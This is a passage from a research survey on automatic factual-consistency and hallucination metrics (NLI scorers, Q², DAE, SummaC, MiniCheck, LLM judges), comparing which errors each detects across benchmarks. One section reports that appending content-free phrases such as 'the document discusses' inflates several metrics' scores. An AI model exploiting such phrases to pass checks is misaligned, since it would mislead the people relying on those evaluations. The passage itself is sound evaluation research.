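The NLI model can also make the opposite mistake and reject what the text states. "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study" entails that Jesse had homework, but the model gave the fact "Jesse has to do homework" a high contradiction probability. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the model treated the first clause as denied because of "even though", or that it failed to distinguish having homework from doing it. All of these examples come from just 30 texts, so they don't show how common such errors are.

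### Swapped roles and wrong relations

A claim can also be wrong because it connects the right people and events in the wrong way. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted the errors in 2,250 machine-written summaries into three groups:

- *Errors within a statement*: a wrong verb, a wrong participant, or a wrong circumstance such as time or place.
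- *Errors between statements*: a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, or a wrong order or cause. In their example, scientists must first show successful human trials of a vaccine and then sequence the DNA of the virus, the reverse of the order in the source.
- *Unverifiable statements*: information from outside the article, or grammar too broken to understand.

To see which errors a metric responds to, they removed one group of errors at a time and measured how much the metric's correlation with human judgments changed. One of their two entailment metrics, FactCC, was trained on summaries with artificial errors. It was the best metric for errors within a statement but responded to hardly any errors between statements. The other, DAE, checks each grammatical link between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and was the best metric for errors between statements. The two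 question-based metrics correlated negatively with these errors. All the metrics correlated only weakly with human judgments overall, and FactCC's correlation was only 0.20.

Pagnoni and colleagues also suggest that entailment metrics miss information from outside the article, but the evidence for this weakness is thin. They base the claim on the BBC summaries, which contain many such errors and on which FactCC's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.07 and DAE's from 0.25 to 0.04. However, FactCC's rank correlation fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, and DAE's rose from 0.24 to 0.28. In their removal test, both metrics also responded well to unverifiable statements.

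A summary with several errors cannot show which one a metric detected. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, avoid this problem with minimal pairs. People took summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and changed as little as possible to introduce exactly one error. In the main task, which produced 693 pairs, the instructions specified the type of error. The researchers then tested 12 metrics in two ways. The first measure, here called "pairs", is the percentage of pairs in which the altered summary gets the lower score. The second is ROC AUC, multiplied by 100, which compares summaries of different articles as well. These are the results for three metrics that use entailment:

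| Error (number of pairs) | SummaC: pairs | SummaC: AUC | Q²: pairs | Q²: AUC | DAE: pairs | DAE: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb, from the article (116) | 61.2 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 57.0 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Wrong verb, new (76) | 67.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 58.7 |
| Wrong participant, from the article (128) | 75.8 | 58.0 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Wrong participant, new (115) | 79.1 | 57.5 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 93.9 | 67.7 |
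| Wrong time or place, from the article (82) | 74.4 | 57.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 86.6 | 63.7 |
| Wrong time or place, new (78) | 73.1 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 85.9 | 61.0 |
| Wrong reference, such as a pronoun (98) | 46.9 | 50.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 86.7 | 60.8 |
| All (693) | 68.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 64.2 | 87.9 | 63.7 |

Q² did best on wrong participants and worst on wrong verbs taken from the article. This fits its design, since it uses only names and noun phrases as answers. It scored 49.1% on those verbs, but a tie counts as a failure, and both summaries get the same score if the altered verb changes no answer. Its ROC AUC of 57.0, above chance, suggests that many of the failures were ties rather than preferences for the altered summary.

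SummaC does worst on wrong references, probably because it scores each sentence separately and so cannot link "he" to a person named in the sentence before. Changing "he" to "she" may therefore have little effect on the score.

DAE ordered 88% of the pairs correctly but had a ROC AUC of only 63.7. An error usually lowers a summary's score, but scores differ so much between articles that no single threshold separates good summaries from bad ones. DAE would therefore be useful for choosing between two versions of the same summary, but much less useful for filtering a collection of summaries of different articles. Some of the original summaries may also contain errors, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors would lower ROC AUC, which treats the originals as consistent, but would affect the pairwise result less, because the altered version is always the worse of the two.

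These errors are harder to detect than those in ordinary machine-written summaries. On a balanced set of CNN and Daily Mail summaries in *TRUE*, SummaC had a ROC AUC of 80.9 and Q² had 83.5, compared with 55.9 and 64.2 in the later test of these errors. The comparison exaggerates the drop for Q² if that test used Q²'s original, smaller models, but the drop for SummaC is even larger.

Language models sometimes report a statement accurately but attribute it to the wrong speaker. In the dialogue summaries that Ferracane and colleagues examined, such misattributions made up 58% of the language models' referential errors but only 5% of BART's, which were nearly all wrong pronouns. A misattributed statement can repeat the original words exactly, with only the speaker's name wrong.

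Reversed links between events, where a claim keeps both events but reverses their order or swaps cause and effect, were the hardest type of error for most of the large models in the test by Bai and colleagues. GPT-4o correctly identified 3% of these errors, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models, identified 27%. But a model had to name the exact type of error, so it may have detected an error but labelled it as another type.

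*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) gave language models summaries that all contained errors and asked them to flag only one type of error at a time, such as changed numbers. GPT-4 found every changed number, but only 24% of the summaries it flagged contained one. Because there were five types of error, flagging every summary would have given about 20%, so GPT-4 could barely tell changed numbers from other errors even when told which to look for.

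Models can learn the distinction through training. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on 15,660 examples, and these identified 87% and 89% of the reversed links. However, the same program produced the training and test errors, so the models may have learned patterns specific to that program. Naturally occurring errors could be harder for them to detect.

### Numbers, degree and hedging

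The smallest errors change a single number or adjective. A source in *TRUE* reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly died aged 92, and the summary gives her age as 87 but is otherwise correct.

A wrong number in a summary may come from the source article. One article in the minimal-pair benchmark reports drugs worth more than $105 million and, separately, nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine. In the altered summary, the drugs are worth more than $250 million. A program that only checks whether each number occurs in the article would accept 250, so a checker has to connect each number with what it measures. Ma and colleagues count wrong quantities as wrong participants, so their results don't show how well the metrics detect wrong quantities alone.

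*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) separates these error types in its test of MARC, an evaluator for AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. GPT-5.2 inserted one error into each of 239 correct answers: a wrong speaker, a changed number, a reversed claim, a wrong time or an invented detail. MARC detected 92% of the errors. Of the 20 it missed, 14 were changed numbers, often a single digit in an otherwise correct and well-organised answer. MARC is not one of the NLI scorers discussed here, so its detection rate does not carry over to them, but the result suggests that numbers remain a weak point even for a checker that catches nearly everything else.

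Qualifying words can matter as much as numbers. Kang and colleagues give the example of a biography that calls Louis Pasteur the "Father of Modern Microbiology", where Wikipedia has "father of microbiology". Only a strict reader would object to the added "modern". In finance, leaving out a qualifier can be a serious error. One of the methods in Bai and colleagues' benchmark shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", which is a different and usually larger figure.

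When Ma and colleagues let people introduce any error they liked, some chose changes of this kind. One article reports that the footballer Jordan Henderson has committed his future to Liverpool, but the altered summary says he is "considering signing" a new deal. Eight of the 12 metrics scored the altered summary lower than the original. Another person edited a different part of the same summary, so that Henderson discouraged a team-mate from signing instead of urging him to, and all 12 metrics scored that version lower.

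Another article mentions a lift that several businesses in a building use. When a summary called the lift shaft "private" instead of "communal", only four metrics gave it a lower score, and SummaC, Q² and DAE were not among them. Nine gave a lower score when the summary changed the lift shaft to a staircase. Catching the first error requires inferring that a lift shared by several businesses is not private. The researchers picked these examples because the metrics struggled with them, so the counts do not measure how often metrics miss such errors. Over all 196 freely chosen errors, DAE ordered 75.5% of the pairs correctly, down from 87.9% in the main task, while SummaC rose from 68.4% to 73.0% and Q² hardly changed.

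SummEdits, the benchmark introduced in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, includes harmless edits as well as harmful ones, because a metric that lowered its score after any change would do well on a test with only harmful edits. An annotator first confirms that a summary is consistent and well written. A person or a language model then makes several small edits, and the same annotator decides whether each edited version is still consistent. In one summary of a scientific paper, replacing "novel" with "new" is harmless, but changing "limited" training data to "abundant" reverses the meaning. Both edits swap one adjective for another, so a checker has to use the meanings of the words to tell them apart.

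A later benchmark of small edits, *SummExecEdit* (2024), was hard even for large language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the most summaries correctly, at 73%. Claude 3 Opus had the highest combined score for detecting and explaining errors, at 0.49 out of 1. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

### What NLI training rewards

Some of these mistakes arise because NLI models learn from labels that reflect what people usually conclude from a text, whereas a consistency checker has to judge what the source itself establishes. In the PASCAL challenge of 2005, which made textual entailment a standard research task, a hypothesis counted as entailed if a typical reader would infer that it was most likely true. Such a reader might well suppose that if a man anticipated cold weather, the weather turned cold. SNLI's writers could likewise rely on their knowledge of the world.

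A second cause is that the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. In 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple classifier could label about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI correctly without seeing the premise, compared with about a third for guessing. The example sentences in SNLI's instructions show how this can happen. "There are animals outdoors" is vague, so it is a safe choice when the sentence must be true. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" adds a purpose that captions rarely mention, so it is probably neutral. Words such as "not" and "nobody" are common in contradictions.

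A model that has learned these patterns may accept vague claims too often and reject specific or negative ones too often. This could affect the net revenue example, because the shortened phrase is vaguer than the full one. No study discussed here has measured how much these patterns contribute to errors in consistency checking.

The third shortcut is word overlap. In 2019, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen) introduced a test called HANS, in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but half of the hypotheses do not follow from their premises. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, usually labelled such pairs as entailment. The training data contain few pairs with high overlap and a label other than entailment, so a model that relies on overlap is rarely wrong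 during training.

Later models rely on word overlap much less, at least when they are large and were trained on difficult examples. PAWS, the paraphrase dataset in *TRUE*, resembles HANS because many of its pairs contain nearly the same words in a different order. Scoring these pairs by word overlap alone gave a ROC AUC of 51.1, close to chance, while the whole-text NLI model reached 86.4.

The minimal pairs also suggest that the entailment metrics rely less on word overlap than ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. A metric that relied on overlap would do much worse on errors made from the article's own words than on errors that bring in new ones. ROUGE-2 ordered 57.1% of minimal pairs correctly for the first kind of error and 77.7% for the second. The gap was far smaller for the three entailment metrics: 70.3% and 74.0% for SummaC, 64.1% and 71.0% for Q², and 87.4% and 88.9% for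 DAE.

Word overlap still causes errors in some models in use. The NLI model in the study by De Santis and colleagues gave high entailment scores to meaningless fragments, such as "Bar is at", apparently because their words occur in the premise. It is much smaller than the model in *TRUE* and was trained on MultiNLI, so its size or training could explain the difference. Language models rarely write such fragments in a summary, but a program that splits text into claims can produce them, and a high score for a fragment would raise the average score.

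### When the label is in doubt

Some apparent failures of the metrics are mistakes by the annotators. *TRUE* analysed 80 examples in which all three of its best metrics disagreed with the human label, and the label was wrong in 35 of them (44%). The label was also wrong in 27 of 100 examples in which only one or two of the metrics disagreed with it, but in only 10 of 100 examples chosen at random. Wrong labels are therefore more common where good metrics disagree with annotators.

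A metric loses points when it correctly judges a mislabelled example, so published scores somewhat understate the accuracy of the best metrics. The effect is probably largest for subtle errors, because annotators who read quickly are likely to miss the same details as a model. *TRUE* suggests that people could recheck the examples on which several metrics contradict the label.

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* describes such a check of AggreFact, a collection of news summaries with human labels. GPT-4 judged 101 summaries inconsistent that were labelled consistent. An annotator read its explanations and found that 80 of them identified a real error, at least in part, so at least 6% of the labels in the collection were wrong. Reading the explanations may have made the annotator more likely to agree with GPT-4. But the check could also have missed many wrong labels, because it covered only summaries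 that were labelled consistent and in which GPT-4 had found an error.

Readers can disagree about other cases even after careful reading. Ferracane and colleagues argue that a circumstantial inference can be acceptable, and even useful, in a summary of an ordinary chat. Guessing that two speakers are related does little harm, but inferring from a discussion of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes could do a great deal. In both cases the source suggests the claim without entailing it, so an NLI model should label both neutral, and the user has to decide which inferences matter.

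Annotators also disagree about the type of error. In the annotation by Pagnoni and colleagues, agreement on whether a sentence was factual had a kappa of 0.58. When all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39. Results by error type are therefore less certain when annotators classified the errors afterwards. Minimal pairs have less of this problem because the person who introduces the error knows what they changed, although Ma and colleagues still had to correct the type in some cases.

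The sentence about philately is hard to classify. A lenient reader could take it to mean that the word is French in origin and that Herpin coined it, which the source supports. *TRUE* counts it as an error because the English word "philately" is not itself French. The annotators of SummEdits could set such cases apart with a third label, "borderline", for edits whose effect depends on interpretation.

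## What different metrics detect, compared and combined

Most of the errors described so far were missed by NLI models or Q². Other metrics base their scores on different evidence, such as shared words or a language model's verdict, so they may miss different errors. Adding a second metric helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

### What each metric measures

*Word overlap* counts how many words of an output also occur in the source. Each of these outputs about the Ebola source has nine words:

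| Output | Words found in the source | Overlap | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014 | 9 | 1.00 | no |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021 | 8 | 0.89 | no |
| American regulators cleared a shot against Ebola in 2019 | 3 | 0.33 | yes |

The first output gets a perfect score because the source mentions 2014 as the year of the outbreak, while the only correct output scores lowest. Simple word counts also ignore order, so they don't change when an output rearranges the source's words.

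*Embedding similarity* compares vectors that represent the meaning of words in context. The version of BERTScore that *TRUE* tested matches each word of the output with the most similar word of the source and averages the similarities. "Shot" can therefore match "vaccine". The vectors also depend on neighbouring words, so swapping two names changes them. On the paraphrase dataset, where word overlap was at chance, BERTScore had a ROC AUC of 77.5 (multiplied by 100). Its vectors came from a model trained on MultiNLI, which may partly explain this result.

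BERTScore did much worse with altered facts, scoring 62.5 on VitaminC, about the same as word overlap (61.4). The vectors for 2019 and 2021 are probably alike, and a wrong year affects only one word in the average.

Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, show that high similarity scores can be misleading. They tested six systems that explain product recommendations, using Amazon reviews as the reference. BERTScores ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but average support for the systems' individual statements, as rated by a small language model, was only 4% to 33%. Part of this gap is due to scale, because BERTScores tend to be high for any two fluent texts on the same subject. The stricter metrics also disagreed with each other. For toys, the XRec system ranked second of six by the language model's ratings but fifth by entailment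 probability.

*Classifiers trained to check factual consistency*, such as AlignScore, take the same two texts as an NLI model but learn from examples closer to the task. According to Bai and colleagues, MiniCheck is trained on document-claim pairs generated for it, FactCG adds training data built from knowledge graphs, and ClearCheck trains on several tasks at once. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck outperformed much bigger models when it was released, and attributes this to its training data. These classifiers usually return a single support score, which cannot distinguish a contradicted claim from an unsupported one. They are also likely to miss errors unlike any in their training data.

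An *LLM judge* uses the two texts, its prompt and what it learned in training. The prompt can specify which errors count. For BEGIN, Kulkarni and colleagues had their judge choose between five descriptions of a reply. Two counted as hallucination, one for replies that conflict with the provided knowledge and one for replies that agree with it but add something. Such a judge can separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones. But it may rely on its own knowledge to accept claims that the source doesn't support.

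### How little metrics agree

Kulkarni and colleagues measured the rank correlation between metrics, which is 1 if two metrics put the outputs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On BEGIN and HaluEval, most correlations were weak or absent. Q² and Knowledge-BERTScore had a mild positive correlation throughout. On BEGIN, UniEval had a moderate negative correlation with the LLM judge. This would be odd if both metrics worked, but a reversed score would produce it.

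They also counted how often two metrics both classified the same output correctly. This overlap was mostly small, but it is hard to interpret because it cannot exceed the accuracy of the worse metric. Q² correctly classified 34% of the replies in the CMU-DoG part of BEGIN, so its overlap with any other metric there was at most 34%.

A large overlap can be just as uninformative. UniEval and Knowledge-BERTScore overlapped by more than 80% on the CMU-DoG part because both flagged nearly every reply, and about 83% of the replies were hallucinated. A metric that flags nearly everything can also seem to agree with a good one. The judge flagged 2,159 of the 2,950 replies and classified 83% of all the replies correctly, which implies that it caught about 2,053 hallucinated ones. A program that flags every reply would catch those too, so the two would overlap on 70% of the replies even though the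 program checks nothing.

The same arithmetic shows how well the judge did on each part of BEGIN:

| Part of BEGIN | Hallucinated replies the judge flagged | Faithful replies the judge flagged | Weighted F1 of the judge | Weighted F1 from flagging nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-DoG | 84% | 21% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Topical-Chat | 62% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 70% | 13% | 0.77 | 0.47 |

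The judge clearly separated the two groups on all three parts, although weighted F1 ranks it below flagging everything on Topical-Chat.

Better metrics also disagree about which claims to flag. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 human-labelled datasets that the paper split into 14. GPT-4-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had almost the same average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%). But of the claims that at least one of these two flagged, both flagged less than 50% on five datasets and less than 65% on nine.

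Such figures do not require the checkers to have different strengths. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, and each checker catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the other 80. Each has a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. If their mistakes are independent, the expected number of claims that both flag is

0.75² × 20 + 0.2² × 80 = 14.45

and the number that at least one flags is 31 + 31 − 14.45 = 47.55. The ratio is 0.30. With these error rates, a ratio of 0.5 would mean that the checkers share more mistakes than chance predicts.

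### What combining metrics can show

Metrics may disagree because each detects a different kind of error, or because some produce mostly noise. Combining them helps distinguish these explanations. Averaging a good metric with a nearly random one usually makes the result worse, so a clear improvement over the individual metrics shows that each adds some information.

An improvement doesn't prove that the metrics specialise, however. If three checkers are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

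0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

even if all three are equally good at every kind of error.

*TRUE* averaged the scores of whole-text NLI, sentence-level NLI and Q². The combined score had a ROC AUC of 86.0 across nine datasets, compared with 81.5 for the best single metric. It beat all three components on every dataset except a set of BBC summaries, where it scored 76.6 and whole-text NLI scored 77.9.

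Averaging the three metrics mostly worked like a majority vote. *TRUE* found 25,761 examples that the average classified correctly but at least one of the metrics did not. In 85.2% of these, only one metric was wrong. In a sample of 100, 47 involved a single metric whose score was close to its threshold, which looks like noise. Another 36 involved a single metric that was far from the right answer, which may indicate a blind spot. Differences between datasets also suggest some specialisation. Q² led on paraphrases and two dialogue datasets, but on another set of BBC summaries it scored 70.9, compared with 83.8 for whole-text NLI.

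Running three large models on every output takes a lot of compute, so *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained one small model on the combined verdicts of three metrics. Two NLI-based metrics and a question-based one scored summaries, dialogue replies and paraphrases. A statistical model estimated each metric's reliability from its agreements and disagreements with the others, without human labels, and then estimated the probability that each text was consistent. After some ordinary NLI training, the small model, which has 435 million parameters, learned to predict these probabilities.

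WeCheck scored 84.8 on the same nine datasets, close to the average of three metrics in *TRUE*, and ran up to 30 times faster than earlier methods. But some of its training texts came from the same paraphrase collection and dialogue systems as the test data, so it may do worse on unfamiliar text.

Kulkarni and colleagues tried a much less even combination. They applied factor analysis to the scores of UniEval, Knowledge-BERTScore, Q², the Critic and the LLM judge. This method finds the direction in which the scores vary most and does not use human labels.

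| Dataset | PR-AUC of the combination | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| BEGIN, Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The combination's results were excellent on two datasets and below chance on three. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, it flagged all but one reply. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend combining metrics because the average PR-AUC of 0.72 was higher than that of any single metric with continuous scores, but the average doesn't show how poorly the combination did on some datasets.

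A likely explanation is that factor analysis does not determine which end of its scale means "hallucinated". If the researchers picked the wrong end for some datasets, a good ranking would be reversed. The scores might also vary most with something other than hallucination, such as reply length. The plain average in *TRUE* avoids both problems because it combines metrics that each work fairly well and all give high scores to consistent texts.

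### Ramprasad and Wallace's stress tests

Two metrics can agree because both respond to the same superficial feature. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for this in QuestEval, the trained variant of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and an LLM judge based on GPT-4o-mini.

**Easy and hard cases.** They first trained a small neural network to predict human consistency labels from surface features alone, including shared word pairs, shared names, the similarity of sentence vectors, the proportion of new words and the length of the source relative to the summary. They called a summary easy if the network predicted its label correctly with high confidence, hard if it predicted the wrong label with high confidence, and medium if its confidence was low.

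All six metrics did best on easy summaries and did poorly on hard ones. Performance dropped sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, while the other four declined less on medium cases. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that current metrics still depend on surface features.

Wrong labels could account for some of the drop. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the network judges 75% of the summaries correctly, whether or not their labels are right. It then disagrees with the label for 30% of summaries, made up of 22.5% that are labelled correctly but that it misjudges, and 7.5% that it judges correctly but whose labels are wrong. Labelling errors would therefore make up a quarter of its apparent mistakes but under 4% of its apparent successes, so even a perfect metric would score worse on the hard cases.

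**Corrections and harmless edits.** The second test paired each summary containing an error with a version corrected by a person. A language model also rewrote the summaries in eight ways meant to preserve their consistency, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences or using synonyms. A good metric should score the corrected version higher, and its scores should barely change after the rewriting.

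Only the LLM judge reliably responded to corrections without also reacting to harmless edits. QuestEval and SummaC showed no meaningful response to the corrections, and SummaC also reacted to harmless edits. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores when a summary expressed the same fact with a negation, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed".

One of the eight edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary that still contained its error. This raised the score a lot on every metric except QuestEval and the judge, often by as much as correcting the error did.

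The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have had an advantage because it also wrote the edits, according to the appendix, although the main text names GPT-4. If the rewriting introduced a mistake, the same model or a closely related one might not detect it when judging. Ramprasad and Wallace checked some of the edits by hand and believe such mistakes were rare.

Next, they tried to raise scores with text that adds no facts. For each metric, they looked for word pairs typical of the highest-scoring fifth of summaries, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". A second phrase asserted that the summary agrees with the document.

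SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases alone more than 0.2 higher than real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. For these four metrics, the gain was often larger than the gain from replacing a small summariser with a much better one. The phrases had little effect on the judge's scores.

Four of the published examples show where the increase comes from, though Ramprasad and Wallace chose them for their effect. The third column of figures is the unweighted mean of the first two.

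| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Mean | Summary with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, averaging explains the whole increase. The phrase dilutes an error as any other correct sentence would, and taking the minimum of the two scores would stop it from raising the result. AlignScore and SummaC scored the combined text above the mean, so averaging explains only part of their increase.

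**Counterfactual sources.** The last test concerned only the LLM judge. Suppose someone changes the Ebola source to date the approval to 2021. A summary that says 2019 is now inconsistent with the source, even though 2019 is the true year. A judge that relies on memorized facts instead of the source will rate that summary higher than one that says 2021.

Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia claims and altered versions of them from the ConflictBank dataset. With genuine sources, the judge scored the unsupported summary higher than the supported one in 0.2% of cases. With altered sources, where the unsupported summary was true, the rate rose to about 3%. The average gap between the two scores also shrank, which makes errors at a fixed threshold more likely.

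The judge still ranked the summaries correctly in about 97% of cases, but the bias matters for fiction, recently changed facts and company documents that differ from common knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace did not run this test on the other metrics, so it is unknown whether NLI models are less affected.

### Current checkers and LLM judges

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that *decision models* had the six highest averages on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. These models choose an answer from a fixed list and give probabilities, without writing any text. The best of them had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model, and it also scored 79.5%.

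These averages depend heavily on the benchmark's labels. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, no leading system exceeds 61%. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), o3-mini, an older LLM judge, scored 84 on a dataset of the same name. The two studies must have used different examples, labels or measures, so their scores are not comparable. Scores within *Verifying the Verifiers* also varied widely by judge. Averaged over the 11 datasets, o3-mini scored 87, GPT-4o 84 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 61.

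Similar averages can conceal very different behaviour. Hobbs and Hinson compared the parts of their system on 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

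The decision models accepted a third of the unsupported claims, while the frontier model rejected a fifth of the supported ones. A combination of all three models beat each decision model by about two points on the full test set, but its 0.4-point lead over the frontier model was not statistically significant.

Agreement between the two decision models was still useful. When both confidently judged a claim to be supported, the claim was supported 98.7% of the time, compared with 78% for all claims. This agreement settled a fifth of the claims without the frontier model.

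The combined system did best on news summaries of several sentences, where one error is easy to miss. It caught 33 of the 57 summaries with an error, while the first decision model caught 21. Much of the gain came from checking one sentence at a time. A rule that compared numbers in the claim with numbers in the source was less successful. Across the whole benchmark, it rejected 107 supported claims (about 0.5% of them) and 29 unsupported ones (about 0.4%).

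#### Copied and reworded claims

Godbole and Jia found that all five checkers they tested, including the two GPT models, depended on wording shared between the claim and the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their word pairs from the source. They also wrongly flagged more supported claims when the wording was very different from the source's.

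This seems to conflict with Ramprasad and Wallace's finding that the LLM judge was robust, but they reworded the same summary, while Godbole and Jia compared different claims. Claims in new words may also be harder to check because they combine facts from several places.

Splitting the source into chunks adds to this problem. Godbole and Jia ran the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on whole documents and again on 500-token chunks. It judged 6% fewer claims to be supported when given chunks. When no single chunk contained all the wording that a claim shared with the document, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims on eight of 11 datasets. The opposite change affected fewer than 5%.

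#### Estimating how often a system makes errors

Companies and researchers also use checkers to estimate what share of a system's claims are unsupported. If the true share is *q*, and a checker catches a share *t* of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of the supported ones, it will report

tq + f(1 − q)

If a checker flags 75% of inconsistent outputs and wrongly flags 20% of consistent ones, it will report an error rate of 25.5% for a system whose true rate is 10%. For a system whose true rate is 40%, it will report 42%, which is almost right. The same checker can therefore overstate the error rate of a good system much more than that of a bad one.

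Godbole and Jia found that, on summaries of interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, while a small version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2 points. The two had the same balanced accuracy on that dataset.

One remedy is to measure *t* and *f* on labelled claims and solve the formula for *q*. This often failed because the values measured on one system's text did not apply to another's. On descriptions of businesses from Yelp data, it raised the average error of the estimate from 15.4 to 26.9 points. Godbole and Jia got better results by taking labelled claims from one system and choosing the threshold at which the checker flagged the same share of them as the human annotators did. For other systems, this reduced the average error from 15.4 to 6.0 points on the Yelp data and from 14.4 to 3.4 points on answers to search questions. Choosing the threshold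 with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on both datasets.

Published hallucination rates depend on the checker in the same way. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard, on which the newest models from four large developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. If newer models reword their sources more, and Vectara's checker shares the bias that Godbole and Jia found, false alarms may account for some of this difference. Nobody has published a test of this. Vectara has also developed an LLM judge whose prompt includes human-labelled examples of hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes this judge as substantially more reliable.

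#### Cost per check

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI frontier model, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. GPT-6 Astra ran at low reasoning effort and returned only a label.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |
| Average balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
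| Unsupported claims passed | 23% | 14% |
| Supported claims rejected | 18% | 27% |

GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much as Jev for the same balanced accuracy, within the margin of error. High reasoning effort raised the cost to $10.70 and made almost no difference to accuracy. But GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for a company that mainly wants to stop unsupported claims, while Jev is better for one that wants few false alarms.

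Jev and GPT-6 Astra made only some of the same mistakes. Jev alone was right about 41 claims, and GPT-6 Astra alone was right about 34. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have judged 87% of the claims correctly, compared with about 80% for Jev and 78% for GPT-6 Astra. Both were wrong about 66 claims, three times as many as would be expected if their mistakes were independent, though some of those claims may be mislabeled.

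Do Rosario and Atef tried to exploit the difference by sending a claim to GPT-6 Astra only when Jev was unsure. This cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and reached 74.1%, but sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well. Such a rule depends on how well Jev's probabilities separate its correct verdicts from its mistakes, and they did this less well (ROC AUC 0.72) than they separated supported from unsupported claims (0.87).

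Combining several small judges is another way to save money. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, which combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. It was about 2.9 points less accurate than a frontier judge and cost one sixty-fourth as much. NLI scorers with a few hundred million parameters can run on ordinary computers without a fee per check. None of these studies compares all the options on the same claims.

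### Which errors each kind of metric detects

The table rates how well each kind of metric handles common errors and two kinds of correct text that often cause false alarms. Ratings marked "M" are based on measurements, and those marked "R" are based on reasoning from how the metric works. The ratings are approximate because the tests used different data and measures. Trained classifiers include decision models.

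| Kind of text | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | NLI scorers | Q² | Trained classifiers | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles in a short sentence | poor (M) | fair (M) | good (M) | good (M) | good (R) | good (R) |
| Altered fact in a short claim | poor (M) | poor (M) | good (M) | good (M) | good (R) | good (R) |
| Unsupported claim | fair (R) | poor (R) | fair (M) | good (M) | fair (R) | good (M) |
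| Wrong verb in a summary | poor (R) | poor (R) | poor (M) | poor (M) | fair (R) | fair (M) |
| One error in a long output | poor (R) | poor (R) | poor (M) | poor (R) | poor (M) | fair (M) |
| Plausible but unsupported inference | poor (R) | poor (R) | poor (M) | fair (R) | poor (R) | fair (M) |
| Correct but reworded (should pass) | poor (M) | poor (M) | poor (M) | fair (M) | fair (M) | fair (M) |
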